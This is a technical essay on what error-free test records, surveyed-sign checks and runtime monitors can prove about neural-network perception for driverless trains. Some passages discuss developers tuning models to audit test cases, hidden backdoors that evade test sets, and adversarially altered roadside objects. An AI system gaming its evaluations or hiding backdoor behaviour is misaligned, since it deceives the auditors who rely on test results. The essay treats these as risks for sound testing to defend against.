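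The design effect describes variance, so using it to set a limit for an error-free record is an approximation, though a simple case shows that it is reasonable. Suppose most signs are never misread, but a few difficult ones are misread on 30% of visits, which gives a correlation of about 0.3. A difficult sign would almost certainly have caused an error in 50 visits, so none of the 60 tested signs is difficult. The engineers can then conclude with 95% confidence that at most 4.9% of all signs are difficult. The error rate is therefore at most 30% of 4.9%, or about 1.5%, very close to the 1.6% in the table. If difficulty varies more smoothly from sign to sign (following a beta distribution, a common choice for unknown probabilities), the same $r$ gives a limit of only about 0.6%, so the approximation is cautious in both cases.

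The formula so far leaves out the dependence between readings on the same journey. Each reading shares its journey with 59 readings of other signs. If any two readings of different signs on one journey have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect rises by $59 \times 0.05 = 2.95$ to 18.65, and the 3,000 readings count as about 161 independent ones.

### Estimating the correlation between visits

If the record contains errors, engineers can estimate $r$ from how the errors are distributed. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines $r$ as the variance between groups divided by the sum of the variance between groups and the variance within them. One-way analysis of variance, a standard method, estimates both variances.

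Suppose the network makes 30 errors in the 3,000 readings, an error rate of 1%. If all 30 happen at one sign, the method gives an $r$ of about 0.59, and the readings count as about 100 independent tests. If they happen at 30 different signs, the estimate is about −0.01. A negative value means that the errors are spread slightly more evenly than chance would spread them. Researchers often set it to zero, as in *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials*, and the readings then count as the full 3,000 tests.

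With few errors, the estimate is very uncertain. A single error can't show whether errors repeat at the same sign, and two errors at different signs would hardly rule out repetition. With no errors, both variances are zero, so the estimate would be zero divided by zero. Estimating the design effect directly has the same problem. Franco (2014) defines that estimate as the observed variance of the error rate divided by $p(1-p)/n$, the variance the rate would have with $n$ independent readings, and both are zero when there are no errors.

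In 1998, Korn and Graubard suggested a method for handling rare events in surveys. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs*, by Gray, Haslett and Kuzmicich, describes how the method divides the sample size by the estimated design effect and puts the result into the exact formula for independent tests. The calculation for the signs uses the same idea, except that the engineers cannot estimate the design effect from their own data, because those data contain no errors.

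*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* uses a model with two unknowns, the probability $x$ that a run fails and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure is followed by another failure. The runs are independent if $\lambda = x$, and every run has the same result as the first if $\lambda = 1$. A system with $x$ = 1% and $\lambda = 1$ has a 99% chance of an error-free record, whether the record has 30 runs or 30 million. Without an estimate of $\lambda$, an error-free record therefore can't distinguish a very reliable system from a much worse one whose runs all succeed or fail together.

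Error-free tests can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence if the runs might be correlated. Suppose the assessor wants a failure probability of at most one in 10,000 and is 75% confident that it is no higher than one in 100,000. If the runs are independent and the probability is exactly one in 100,000, the system has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. A system with a probability just above one in 10,000 misses the requirement, but if its runs are perfectly correlated, they all pass or fail together, and it has a 99.99% chance of completing them without a failure. If the assessor gave the second system any weight at the start, the long error-free record should increase that weight relative to the first. In practice, such a record could mean that the test cases were unusually easy or that the test set-up missed errors.

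If an assessor thinks the software may contain no faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. With a 70% belief in no faults and a 10% belief in positive correlation, for example, worst-case confidence approaches 70/80, or 87.5%. An assessor of a perception network has no such belief to rely on.

A few isolated errors can help the assessor, because they show that failures don't come in long runs. In the paper's driverless-car example, confidence eventually approaches certainty for records with some failures but not for the error-free record. But each additional error also requires much more testing.

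Engineers with an error-free record therefore have to take $r$ from another source, such as another line or an earlier version of the network that made enough errors. PlasmoGenEpi notes that $r$ does not change with the number of readings, whereas the design effect does, so $r$ is the better number to carry over. But retraining may remove the scattered errors first and leave those concentrated on a few signs, which would make the new network's $r$ higher than the old one's. Even when the network makes no errors, the distance at which it first reads a sign varies between signs. Engineers could measure this variation to see which signs are harder, though the correlation between distances need not equal the correlation between errors. If none of these sources is convincing, the safe choice is $r = 1$, which means counting signs and ignoring the repeat visits.

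### Whole rooms as single tests

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows how to avoid estimating $r$ by treating a whole environment as one test. In the study, a four-legged robot walks through rooms full of chairs. A ready-made neural network draws boxes around the chairs, and a planning program steers the robot around the boxes. If a box is too small or missing, the robot may treat part of a chair as free space.

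They simulated 400 rooms of 8 by 8 metres, each with one to five chairs, and ran the network from 2,000 positions in every room. For each room, they computed the smallest margin that would make the boxes enclose every visible chair from *all* 2,000 positions. This reduced the 800,000 views to 400 numbers, one per room. They then chose a margin large enough for most of the rooms, a method known as conformal prediction.

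They wanted the margin to be sufficient in at least 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence. The calculation treats the 400 tested rooms as independent tests and requires a margin that worked in roughly 89% of them, because those rooms might have been easier than average. That margin was 0.75 m. If the planner stays within the space estimated to be free, the probability of a collision during a run is then also at most 15%.

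Using the worst position in each room also means that the robot's path doesn't matter, as long as the margin works from every position. If engineers instead chose the margin from errors recorded along the robot's path through some rooms, the larger boxes would make the robot take a different path, and it would see the chairs from positions that the test did not cover.

Dixit and colleagues compared this worst-case margin with one based on errors averaged over both rooms and positions, which was only 0.05 m. In 100 new simulated rooms, the averaged version misclassified part of a chair as free space in 54% of rooms, and in 64% after they changed the planner's settings, although the allowed rate was 15%. With the worst-case margin, the rates were 0% and 2%, and the robot never hit a chair. Averaging failed because a rare error at one of 2,000 positions has little effect on the average, but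 passing just one such position can be enough for a robot to collide.

The number of rooms also limited performance. With 300 of the 400 rooms used to train the network further and only 100 to choose the margin, the margin grew to 0.93 m and the robot reached its goal in 76% of the test rooms. With 200 rooms for each purpose, the margin was 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94%.

They also tested a real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs. It was safe in 90% of them, while the averaged version hit a chair in half. This is encouraging, but 27 successes in 30 alone would show only that the chance of a safe run is at least 76%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee does not strictly apply to the real rooms, because they were drawn differently from the simulated ones and had four to eight chairs instead of one to five. It also does not cover moving obstacles, or positions other than the 2,000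 sampled ones.

The method also works for a train if the output is a distance. After each of the 50 journeys, the engineers note the largest distance error at any of the 60 signs. If the largest of these 50 errors is 4 m, they can claim with 95% confidence that the next journey has a probability of at least 94.2% of staying within 4 m at every sign. The 94.2% is the same as before and again assumes that the journeys are independent and similar. The engineers have to fix the rule in advance, but they can take the 4 m from the data. If the output is the number on a sign, no margin can cover an error such as reading "60" as "80", so they can only count the journeys on which the network misread at least one sign.

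## What do the checks say about places, objects and conditions that were not checked?

The limits calculated so far assume that the test journeys encounter each kind of sign, weather and light as often as trains in service do. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* makes the same assumption, modelling each test as a demand that occurs at random according to an operational profile. A test programme can easily break this assumption, for example if the crew works office hours and collects few readings at night, or finishes in September and collects none in snow.

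### Tested by day, running at night

Suppose 5% of the 3,000 readings took place at night, but 40% of service does. The engineers then have 150 readings at night and 2,850 by day, all without an error. If the network misreads a sign with probability $p_d$ by day and $p_n$ at night, its error rate in service is $0.6p_d + 0.4p_n$. The 95% limit is the highest value of this rate that still gives the error-free record a probability of at least 5%:

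$$(1-p_d)^{2850}(1-p_n)^{150} \ge 0.05.$$

The worst case puts all the errors at night, when the test took few readings. Then $p_d = 0$ and $p_n = 1 - 0.05^{1/150}$, or 1.98%, so the error rate in service could be as high as $0.4 \times 1.98\%$, or 0.79%. This is about eight times the 0.1% limit for a test with the same mix of day and night as the service, because night makes up an eight times larger share of the service than of the actual test. For a journey entirely at night, the guaranteed probability of no error is $0.05^{60/150}$, or 30%.

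| Night readings out of 3,000 | Limit if 40% of service is at night |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 150 | 0.79% |
| 600 | 0.20% |
| 1,200 | 0.10% |
| 2,400 | 0.30% |

The last row is worse than the one above it because the test now has too few readings by day. With more than two classes, the limit is roughly three times the largest ratio of a class's share of service to its number of readings. Another 1,050 night readings would bring the 0.79% back down to 0.1%, but another 100,000 day readings would not lower it. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, likewise hold that the number of tests in each class should be proportional to how often the class occurs, and they give a way to calculate a bound when it isn't.

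A mismatch also distorts the estimated error rate. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who does the reverse measures 86%. In Germany, cats outnumber dogs by about four to three, so the accuracy in use is 90.7%. Either tester could have got 90.7% by weighting the accuracies for cats and dogs four to three.

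The same weighting works for signs. If the network made three errors in the 150 night readings and one in the 2,850 day readings, the error rate would be 0.13% unweighted and 0.82% weighted. Wiesbrock cautions that weighting also changes the statistical significance, and here the weighted rate depends almost entirely on the three night errors. If there are no errors, the weighted estimate is zero whatever the weights, so the engineers have to recalculate the limit instead.

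A railway may also change its timetable after the test. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes monitoring the profile during operation and updating the risk estimate whenever the profile changes. The paper's formula sets a class's failure probability after $t$ tests at $1/(2+t)$, the average error rate that a uniform prior gives after $t$ passes, and multiplies it by the class's current share of the profile. For the signs, the estimated risk would rise from 0.07% to 0.28% if the share of night service went from 5% to 40%. The operator can then run enough extra tests to bring the risk back to its old level, keep running a fixed number of tests so that it gradually falls, or combine the two.

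### Kinds of encounter that never came up

Suppose 10% of encounters in service are with snow-covered signs, and the test included none. If the engineers assume nothing about these signs, they must allow for the network misreading all of them. With a limit of 0.1% on the error rate for clear signs, the limit on the overall error rate is then $0.1 \times 100\% + 0.9 \times 0.1\%$, or about 10.1%. A million error-free readings of clear signs would only lower it to 10.0003%.

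Weighting cannot correct for an untested class, because there are no results to weight. Wiesbrock's method therefore requires tests in every class that occurs with a non-negligible probability. The rule of $1/(2+t)$ gives an untested class an error rate of 50%, which comes entirely from the prior and would add 5 percentage points to the total here.

The effect on a journey depends on how the untested encounters are spread across journeys. If snow covers every sign on the line on one day in ten, a randomly chosen journey still has at least a $0.9 \times 94.2\%$, or 85%, probability of being free of error. If instead six of the 60 signs on every journey are of a type the engineers never tested, the guaranteed probability is zero.

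A better limit requires an assumption about how much snow raises the error rate. If the engineers could justify assuming that the network misreads snow-covered signs at most 20 times as often as clear ones, the overall limit would be $0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 2\%$, or 0.29%. They might get such a factor from another line with more snow or from experiments with covered signs, but not from the June readings.

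Reading fixed signs gives no direct evidence about detecting people. If someone disabled only the part of the network that outputs "person", all 3,000 sign readings would stay the same. The readings may give some indirect evidence, since a network often uses the same early layers for signs and people, and a dirty lens affects both. But a black-box tester cannot see which layers the two tasks share, and people vary in posture, clothing and movement as signs don't. The railway needs separate tests for people, for example with dummies or other obstacles placed on a track.

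Even when tests include people, an average miss rate can hide a dangerous weakness. Wiesbrock considers a requirement that a system miss at most one person in $10^8$. Suppose it misses one in $10^{10}$ people with light skin and two in $10^8$ people with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in $10^8$, so the system seems to meet the requirement even though people with dark skin face 200 times the risk. He proposes setting the requirement for each group separately and testing each group under the mix of other conditions in which it occurs. At 95% confidence, each group then needs about 300 million encounters without a miss.

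### Between two checked positions

The signs on the example line are about 2 km apart, and the train also depends on its cameras between them. Suppose the network outputs the distance to the neighbouring track, and the engineers check it at 60 surveyed positions with a tolerance of 1 m. If the error at a position is 0.5 m, the network passes with 0.5 m to spare. If they also knew that the error can change by at most $L$ metres per metre travelled, the pass would cover every position within

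$$r = \frac{0.5}{L}$$

metres. With $L = 0.1$, that is 5 m on either side. The 60 checks together would cover 600 m, or 0.5% of the 120 km line, and covering all of it would take 12,000 checks, one every 10 m. Even this would hold only for the light and weather during the checks. The method also doesn't work for a sign's number, because "80" can turn into "60" without passing through anything in between.

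Black-box tests cannot establish $L$. If the error is 0.2 m at one position and 0.3 m at another 10 m further on, it changed by an average of at least 0.01 m per metre, but it may have risen to 3 m and fallen again on the way. Checking at closer intervals can reveal a steeper change, but cannot rule out a still steeper one between the positions checked. Even when the train moves smoothly, the error can change sharply, because a network can turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in its output.

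A statistical model can replace the missing $L$. A *Gaussian process* treats the unknown error as a random curve whose values at any set of positions follow a joint normal distribution. Its covariance function specifies how closely the errors at two positions are related, and this relation is usually stronger when the positions are nearer. The model uses the errors measured at the checked positions to calculate a mean and a variance for the error at every other position.

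A low risk at each position doesn't mean a low risk over a whole stretch. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, give the example of ten independent points that are each safe with a probability of 85%. All ten are safe with a probability of only $0.85^{10}$, or 19.7%. For a Gaussian process, they derive a limit on the probability that the output *anywhere* in a region differs from the output at a checked point by more than $\delta$ in a given direction:

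$$P \le e^{-\eta^2/(2\xi)}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the largest variance of the difference between the checked point and any other point in the region. The value of $\eta$ is $\delta$ minus the largest expected change under the model, minus an allowance for the peaks of the random fluctuations. The formula applies only if $\eta$ is positive. For example, if the network has $\delta = 0.5$ m to spare, the deductions total 0.2 m, and the largest standard deviation is 0.1 m, then $\eta = 0.3$ m and $\xi = 0.01$ m². The probability of exceeding the margin somewhere in the region is then at most $e^{-4.5}$, or 1.1%.

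This 1.1% is reliable only if the covariance function is accurate. If the engineers choose a function in which errors change slowly over 50 m, but the network's output jumps whenever a mast enters the picture, the true risk may be far higher. They can fit the function to their checks, but they still have to assume that it holds between the checked locations. Cardelli and colleagues justify applying the model to networks on the grounds that fully connected networks approach a Gaussian process as the number of units grows without limit. They try it on small pictures of handwritten digits, which is a very different case from a finite network that processes railway scenes.

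### Proofs over tiles of positions

Someone with access to the network's parameters can use proof to cover the positions between those checked, at least in a simple world. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, did this for a small network that estimates a camera's sideways offset from the middle of a road and its viewing angle. The angle ranges up to 60 degrees to either side, and the offset up to 2 m at their suggested scale of 5 cm per unit.

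They divided these offsets and angles into 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. One tile might cover offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 units, so the correct output for any image from that tile lies in the same range. A geometric model of the road and camera gives the range of brightness that each pixel can have as the camera moves within the tile. A solver then uses the network's parameters to calculate the range of outputs for all images within those pixel ranges. If the outputs lie between 9.8 and 10.4, the error is at most the larger of $10.4 - 10.0$ and $10.1 - 9.8$, which is 0.4 units, or 2 cm.

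Over all tiles, the proven limit on the offset error was 12.66 units, about 63 cm, and over 99% of the range of positions and angles it was below 13 cm. The largest error found by sampling within the tiles was about 46 cm. Sampling can miss the worst position, whereas the 63 cm limit holds for every position but may be somewhat too high. Even for a perfect network, the limit would equal the width of a tile. Smaller tiles therefore give tighter limits, but more limits have to be calculated.

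The proof replaces $L$ with the network's parameters and an exact model of how a position produces an image, and a black-box tester has neither. In Yang and Rinard's model, the road is flat, its three lines have fixed brightness, the sky is black, and the image is 32 by 32 pixels. They expect the method to work for other problems with few variables and a precisely modelled camera. Railway scenes have many more variables, and each one multiplies the number of tiles. The 960,000 tiles took about 15 hours on 40 processors. Adding the height of the sun in 100 steps would make 96 million tiles, which would take about two months at the same speed.

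Where nobody can write down an exact image model, a second network can learn one from examples. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) trained a generator to draw a lane marker as seen at any given distance and angle, using 10,000 simulated pictures reduced to 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels. They then divided the distances and angles into 400 cells and used a solver to try to prove, for each cell, that the perception network's distance estimate is always within 0.25 m of the correct distance. The solver proved this for 55% of the cells, found an error in 14%, and could do neither for 32% (figures rounded). This took 208 hours. In a second experiment with breaks in the painted line, the solver proved the estimate accurate for only 37% of the cells, even with a tolerance of 0.5 m.

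As with the generated vehicle pictures in the verification competition, someone still has to show that the generator's pictures include the camera's. To test an image model, engineers could use Yang and Rinard's method to calculate the permitted range of every pixel at a surveyed position, then check whether a real photograph falls within those ranges. Such checks could refute the image model but not prove it, and black-box tests of the network have the same limitation.

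### Can anyone draw a random sample of images?

Testing by sampling does not need an image model, but the sample must be random. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that testers generally cannot get a random sample of images, because nobody can list all the images a camera might record and draw from that list. Instead, people collect the images they can find, often sorting them into groups such as sunny and rainy scenes. Goldman and Tsotsos compare this to quota sampling in opinion polls, where interviewers question whoever is available until they have a fixed number of people from each group.

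Their argument uses a formula for the expected squared difference between the accuracy in a sample of $n$ images and the accuracy over all $N$ possible images:

$$\text{mean squared error} = E[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\times\sigma^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the results over all images, which is at most 1/4 if each output is either right or wrong. The correlation $\rho$ measures whether the selection favours images that the network gets right. In a random sample, $E[\rho^2]$ is $1/(N-1)$, so the mean squared error is close to $\sigma^2/n$ and shrinks as the sample grows. In any other sample, $\rho$ is unknown, and the tester cannot estimate it from the sample. If such a sample is smaller than half the population, the mean squared error is guaranteed only to be at most about $\sigma^2$, however many images the tester collects.

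Goldman and Tsotsos also calculate that if a tester sampled half of all possible images with a correlation of 0.1, the result would be only as precise as a random sample of 100. They conclude that a tester who wants to be within 5 percentage points needs at least half of all images. That conclusion is too strong, because a small sample cannot have a correlation of 0.1. By their own limit, a billion images out of $10^{20}$ cannot have a correlation above about 0.000003. They are still right on the more basic point that if the selection is biased, collecting more images in the same way only measures the wrong number more precisely.

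Weighting helps only if the classes account for the bias. Suppose the engineers correctly weight their night readings to 40%, but took all 150 on clear nights. The weights correct the share of night service, but the sample still has no night readings in rain or fog.

Goldman and Tsotsos allow for exceptions, such as a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital. Using it for other hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar.

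Fixed objects on an existing railway seem closer to this exception than to a collection of internet pictures. Nobody can list the images, but the railway has a list of its signs and a timetable. Engineers can pick a sign and a scheduled train at random and record the reading, which gives them an image from the right population. They could also record every encounter in ordinary service for a year. Either method works for the current line and year, as long as invalid checks don't exclude certain signs from the sample. People on the track appear on no list, so Goldman and Tsotsos's objection still applies fully to them.

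### A probability model of the railway

Wiesbrock's proposal of September 2026 starts instead with an ontology, a structured description of everything that can occur in the operational design domain. For a train, the ontology describes the track as a series of segments, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Each signal has a type, a state and a position along, beside and above the track. The ontology also covers the weather, crossing roads and other traffic. Wiesbrock divides the range of each measured quantity into classes such as "short", "medium" and "long", so that every situation belongs to exactly one combination of classes.

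The new part is a probability for each combination. There are too many to list by hand, so the tester specifies only how often each property occurs and describes the dependencies with simple functions, such as fewer pedestrians being about on rainy days. Algorithms then calculate the probabilities. A tester can draw test cases from this model and use standard statistics to work out how many are needed. For example, estimating an error rate near 0.05% to within 0.05 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 7,700 cases by one of Wiesbrock's formulas. Such a test would contain only about four errors, so the normal approximation behind the formula is rough.

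Goldman and Tsotsos object that a tester has no description of the population to use for sampling or weighting. Wiesbrock supplies one, which partly answers the objection. Its assumptions are explicit, so a railway can compare the modelled share of rain or tight curves with its own records. The customer, developer and tester can agree on the description before anyone runs a test.

Goldman and Tsotsos say that weighting works only if the network performs almost equally well throughout each class. Wiesbrock wants testers to keep dividing the classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same across each one, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. The two papers largely agree on the condition but differ on what to do when it can't be met. Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the population is better than none, and reports that even rough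 models did significantly better in experiments than combinatorial tests, which try different combinations of properties regardless of how often they occur.

That is a good reason to use his model for comparing networks or planning a test. It is a weaker basis for a safety limit, which must also allow for error in the model. If the model omits or misclassifies 2% of the encounters in service, the true error rate can be up to 2 percentage points higher than the calculated one. That difference is 20 times the 0.1% limit in the example. Wiesbrock also recommends simulation, because labelled real images take so long to collect. The engineers would then need evidence that the network performs the same on simulated images as on real ones.

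### Tuning to the test sites

Training the network on the test sites can also make them unrepresentative. If the training images include pictures of the 60 surveyed signs, the network may learn to output "80" from the bridge behind a sign rather than from the sign itself. Goldman and Tsotsos describe a similar shortcut, a model that recognises ships by the water around them. As long as the sign and the bridge stay the same, the readings stay correct, so the claim about the next journey on this line still holds, but the claim about another line does not. The network may also continue to output "80" after the railway has replaced the sign with a "60".

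This can happen without any intention to cheat. Goldman and Tsotsos cite research in which image classifiers did much worse on new test sets that the researchers had assembled in the same way as the originals.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers with information about black-box tests can deliberately change a model's outputs on the test cases without fixing its underlying flaws. Known-output checks are especially open to this because both the places and the correct answers are on file. If the system receives the train's position, the developer could store the 60 answers. A tester who sees only the output "80" cannot tell whether it came from the camera or from the stored list. Such a list can be a useful safeguard in service, but checking it against the survey does not test perception.

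One remedy is to choose the test sites only after the developer has handed over the final version of the network. An independent tester then draws, say, 60 of the railway's 600 signs at random. If the network reads all 60 correctly, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 27 of the 600 are signs it would always misread. If there were 28 or more, a random draw of 60 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. The tester cannot draw this conclusion if the developer chose the 60 signs or knew in advance which they were.

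After each repair to the network, the tester needs a new set of withheld signs, so at 60 signs per round the railway's 600 signs run out after ten rounds. The tester must also keep the recorded images from the developer between rounds. Selecting signs at random does not protect against a weakness in untested conditions, such as snow, and the 600 signs may differ from those of another railway.

Testers can also change the scene on a closed track by covering a sign or temporarily mounting one with a different number. A network that relies on the background, or a system that relies on a stored list, will probably still output the old number. This takes work at every site, so testers can do it for only a few. Casper and colleagues recommend also giving auditors access to information about the training data and development methods, which a tester could use to find out whether the developer trained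 on pictures of the test sites. The tester would then depend on the developer's records being complete.

### When someone alters the scene

An opponent may alter objects that the camera sees. *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) showed in simulation that an altered roadside object can divert a vehicle steered by a neural network. The object can be one that the network is not meant to read, so checks at every speed sign might not include it.

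An upper limit on the error rate in random conditions does not apply when an opponent chooses the conditions. Suppose the network fails in one in 10,000 of the scenes that occur in service, so a train that meets scenes at random has a 0.01% chance of an error each time. An opponent who can recreate one of the failing scenes can cause an error nearly every time, and can choose where and when to do so, as someone who sends false position signals can. The opponent may also create a scene that never occurs in normal service, which the 0.01% doesn't cover. More error-free journeys would lower the limit for ordinary traffic but would not reduce the risk from an opponent.

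Developers can also search for such weaknesses. Casper and colleagues argue that searches with access to a network's internals find unusual failures more efficiently and reliably than black-box searches, so a network that withstands them deserves more confidence. They also mention backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that typical test sets fail to reveal. A network with a backdoor that responds only to a particular pattern can pass all 3,000 checks if that pattern never appears on the test line. Even when a search finds nothing, a better one might have found something.

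The railway can also reduce what an opponent gains by successfully altering a sign. Inspectors can look for tampered signs, and a stored list of speed limits, the second channel suggested earlier, can block any reading that is too high. An opponent could then still alter a sign to slow the train down, but not to speed it up.

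## What does a check passed during a journey say about the next stretch?

A train in service passes the same surveyed signs as a test train, so its computer can compare the network's output with the survey during the journey. The network may read the "80" at kilometre 31.4 correctly, but the next sign is about 2 km further on. How far the train can rely on its perception between the two signs depends on how long the causes of errors last.

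A correct reading is good evidence against a persistent fault, such as a dirty lens, a misaligned camera or a faulty software update, because a fault that lasts until someone repairs it would probably have spoiled this reading too. It is almost no evidence about momentary misreadings, which come from one particular view and end once the train has passed. A branch covering part of a number could cause one. With a uniform prior, the chance of misreading the next sign is 1 in 3,002 after 3,000 correct readings and 1 in 3,003 after one more.

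Some causes of missed detections last for minutes. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska) mentions a low sun in line with the rails, which can saturate the sensor and stop the train detecting a light. A pass in these conditions is some evidence about the next sign on the same straight, but a pass just before a bend is not evidence about the signs after it, because the bend may turn the camera into the sun.

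### New faults between two signs

Suppose persistent faults arise at random at a rate of $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ per kilometre, or one in 10,000 km on average. The probability of at least one new fault within $d$ kilometres is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda d} \approx \lambda d.$$

The chance that a new fault arises is 0.02% over the 2 km to the next sign and 1.2% over the whole 120 km line. The checks shorten the distance that the train travels with a fault, but they don't change the chance that one arises. If every fault shows up at the next sign, that distance is 1 km on average, compared with 60 km if nobody checks before the end of the line. Averaged over all journeys, the train travels about 12 m per journey with a new fault instead of 720 m.

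If the network also recognises overhead-line masts, the distance between checks can be shorter still. With masts 60 m apart, the chance of a new fault between two checks is 0.0006%. But a mast is easier to recognise than a number, so a slightly blurred lens might make the network misread signs without affecting the mast checks.

A rate per kilometre doesn't describe faulty software updates, because the fault arises when engineers install the update. Checking perception against a surveyed sign at the depot exit would be a good way to catch it. If the whole fleet receives the same update, a failure on one train is also a reason to hold back the others.

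### One pass and many passes

A check can miss a fault that is already there. Suppose 1% of journeys start with a persistent fault, a faulty system fails a check 90% of the time, and a healthy system nearly always passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault after one pass is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 0.1\%.$$

The first pass lowers the probability of a fault by a factor of ten, to 0.1%. A second pass would lower it to 0.01% only if a fault missed at the first sign still had a 90% chance of showing at the next. Some faults never show at signs. If all the signs are on the right, for example, dirt on the left of the lens may hide a person beside the track but never cover a sign. If 90% of faults show at every sign and the other 10% show at none, the first pass still lowers the probability to 0.1%, but later passes don't lower it further.

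The table also includes the 0.02% chance of a new fault before each further sign.

| Checks passed in a row | If every fault has a 90% chance of showing at each sign | If 10% of faults never show at a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.012% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.12% |
| 60 | 0.002% | 0.22% |

In the middle column, new faults keep the probability from falling below about 0.002%. In the right-hand column, the probability is higher at the end of the line than after the first sign, because hidden faults accumulate while the train keeps passing the checks. It seems safer to use the right-hand column unless engineers have evidence about which faults the checks reveal.

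Testers can get such evidence by causing faults deliberately and counting how many checks fail. For example, they can cover different parts of the lens, turn the camera slightly or install an older version of the software. Turning the camera by one degree moves a sign 35 pixels from its expected place in the image. A check that compares only the sign's number would still pass, but one that also compares its location would fail if its tolerance were less than 35 pixels. For weather, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues recorded a vehicle with radar, lidar and camera, by day and night, in a facility with adjustable rain and fog (*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, 2023). From the recordings, they developed a method that estimates which parts of the sensor data are degraded and how badly.

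### After a failed check

A failed check doesn't always mean that the train has a persistent fault. Suppose a healthy train fails 0.1% of its checks because of momentary misreadings and mistakes in the survey. Over 60 signs, 5.8% of journeys then include a false alarm, while only 1.2% include a new fault. After a run of passes, the probability of a fault just before a check is about 0.022% if the middle column of the table applies. If the train fails that check, the probability rises to

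$$\frac{0.00022 \times 0.9}{0.00022 \times 0.9 + 0.99978 \times 0.001} \approx 17\%.$$

If it fails at the next sign too, the probability is over 99%. If it passes there, the probability is about 2%, which is still far higher than before the failure. A reasonable rule is therefore to slow down after one failure and stop after two in a row.

A train needs much more distance to stop than a car. With an assumed deceleration of 0.7 m/s², a train at 100 km/h needs about 550 m and 40 seconds. In the worst case, a fault arises just after the train passes one sign and is detected only at the next, 2 km later, and the train then travels another 550 m before it stops. At 40 km/h it could stop within 90 m, so slowing down already removes most of the danger from an obstacle that the network detects late, but it doesn't help if the network never detects the obstacle. With a check at a mast every 60 m,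 the stopping distance from 100 km/h would be much longer than the distance between checks, so checking even more often would gain little.

Haxthausen and colleagues divide a train's operation into four levels: normal autonomous running, autonomous running with reduced performance, remote control, and manual control by a driver who boards the train. In their design, the train slows down if it does not know its position precisely enough, and speeds up again after passing a balise. The rules for changing level are fixed in advance and need no machine learning. They also note that remote control is useful only if the train can detect that it needs help, and a failed check is one sign that it does. But the remote operator needs a working view, and if the fault is a dirty lens, the operator sees the same dirty picture unless there is another camera.

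For road vehicles, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, propose a response that begins within the perception system. Several different networks process the scene, and a voting program excludes any whose output deviates too far from the others. If a separate monitor finds an object unlike those in the training data, the car switches to a simpler program without machine learning, which groups lidar points and classifies them by size and shape. The last resorts are an emergency stop and a human operator at a control centre. Because the car can keep driving after a single network fails, false alarms are less disruptive than if every alarm led to a stop.

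Outdated survey entries are a disruptive cause of false alarms because every passing train slows down unnecessarily. If the railway changes the limits along a whole stretch without updating the survey, healthy trains fail several checks in a row, and the 99% calculated above no longer holds. Haxthausen and colleagues expect landmark models to go out of date as vegetation grows and new buildings and noise barriers go up, and even a ban on effective weedkillers could change how the trackside looks. A control centre can often tell the causes apart by comparing trains. If many trains fail at one sign and pass at its neighbours, the entry is probably wrong or the sign is hard to read. A train that fails at several signs where others pass is probably faulty.

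### Comparing sensors with each other

Between surveyed objects, a train can use runtime monitors, programs that look for signs of error while the perception system is running, without needing the correct answer. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) sorts them by whether they rely on past experience, on inconsistencies, or on the network's confidence in its output.

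Comparing sensors requires no access to the inside of a network. Antonante and colleagues tested this in a simulator with Baidu's Apollo driving software, comparing the objects reported by camera, lidar, radar and the program that merges all three. For each of the six pairs, separate tests checked whether the number, positions (within 2.5 m) and classes of the objects matched, which makes 18 tests every 0.3 seconds. The simplest rule, to raise an alarm whenever any test failed, was correct for 89% of 165 test samples. The samples came from a small set of designed scenes, so this figure may not hold in ordinary traffic.

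In another scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and this disagreement triggered an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. A train at 100 km/h would have needed 40 seconds and would have hit the deer. The alarm also stopped for a few metres when the deer left the radar's field of view, because the camera and the lidar both missed it and therefore agreed.

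An earlier paper, *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020), uses a 1960s theory about computers that test each other to explain what such comparisons can achieve. The theory assumes that a working computer judges the others correctly, while a faulty one may give any verdict. Identifying up to $t$ faulty computers with certainty requires at least $2t+1$ computers, each tested by at least $t$ others. With three sensor systems, engineers can therefore identify at most one faulty system.

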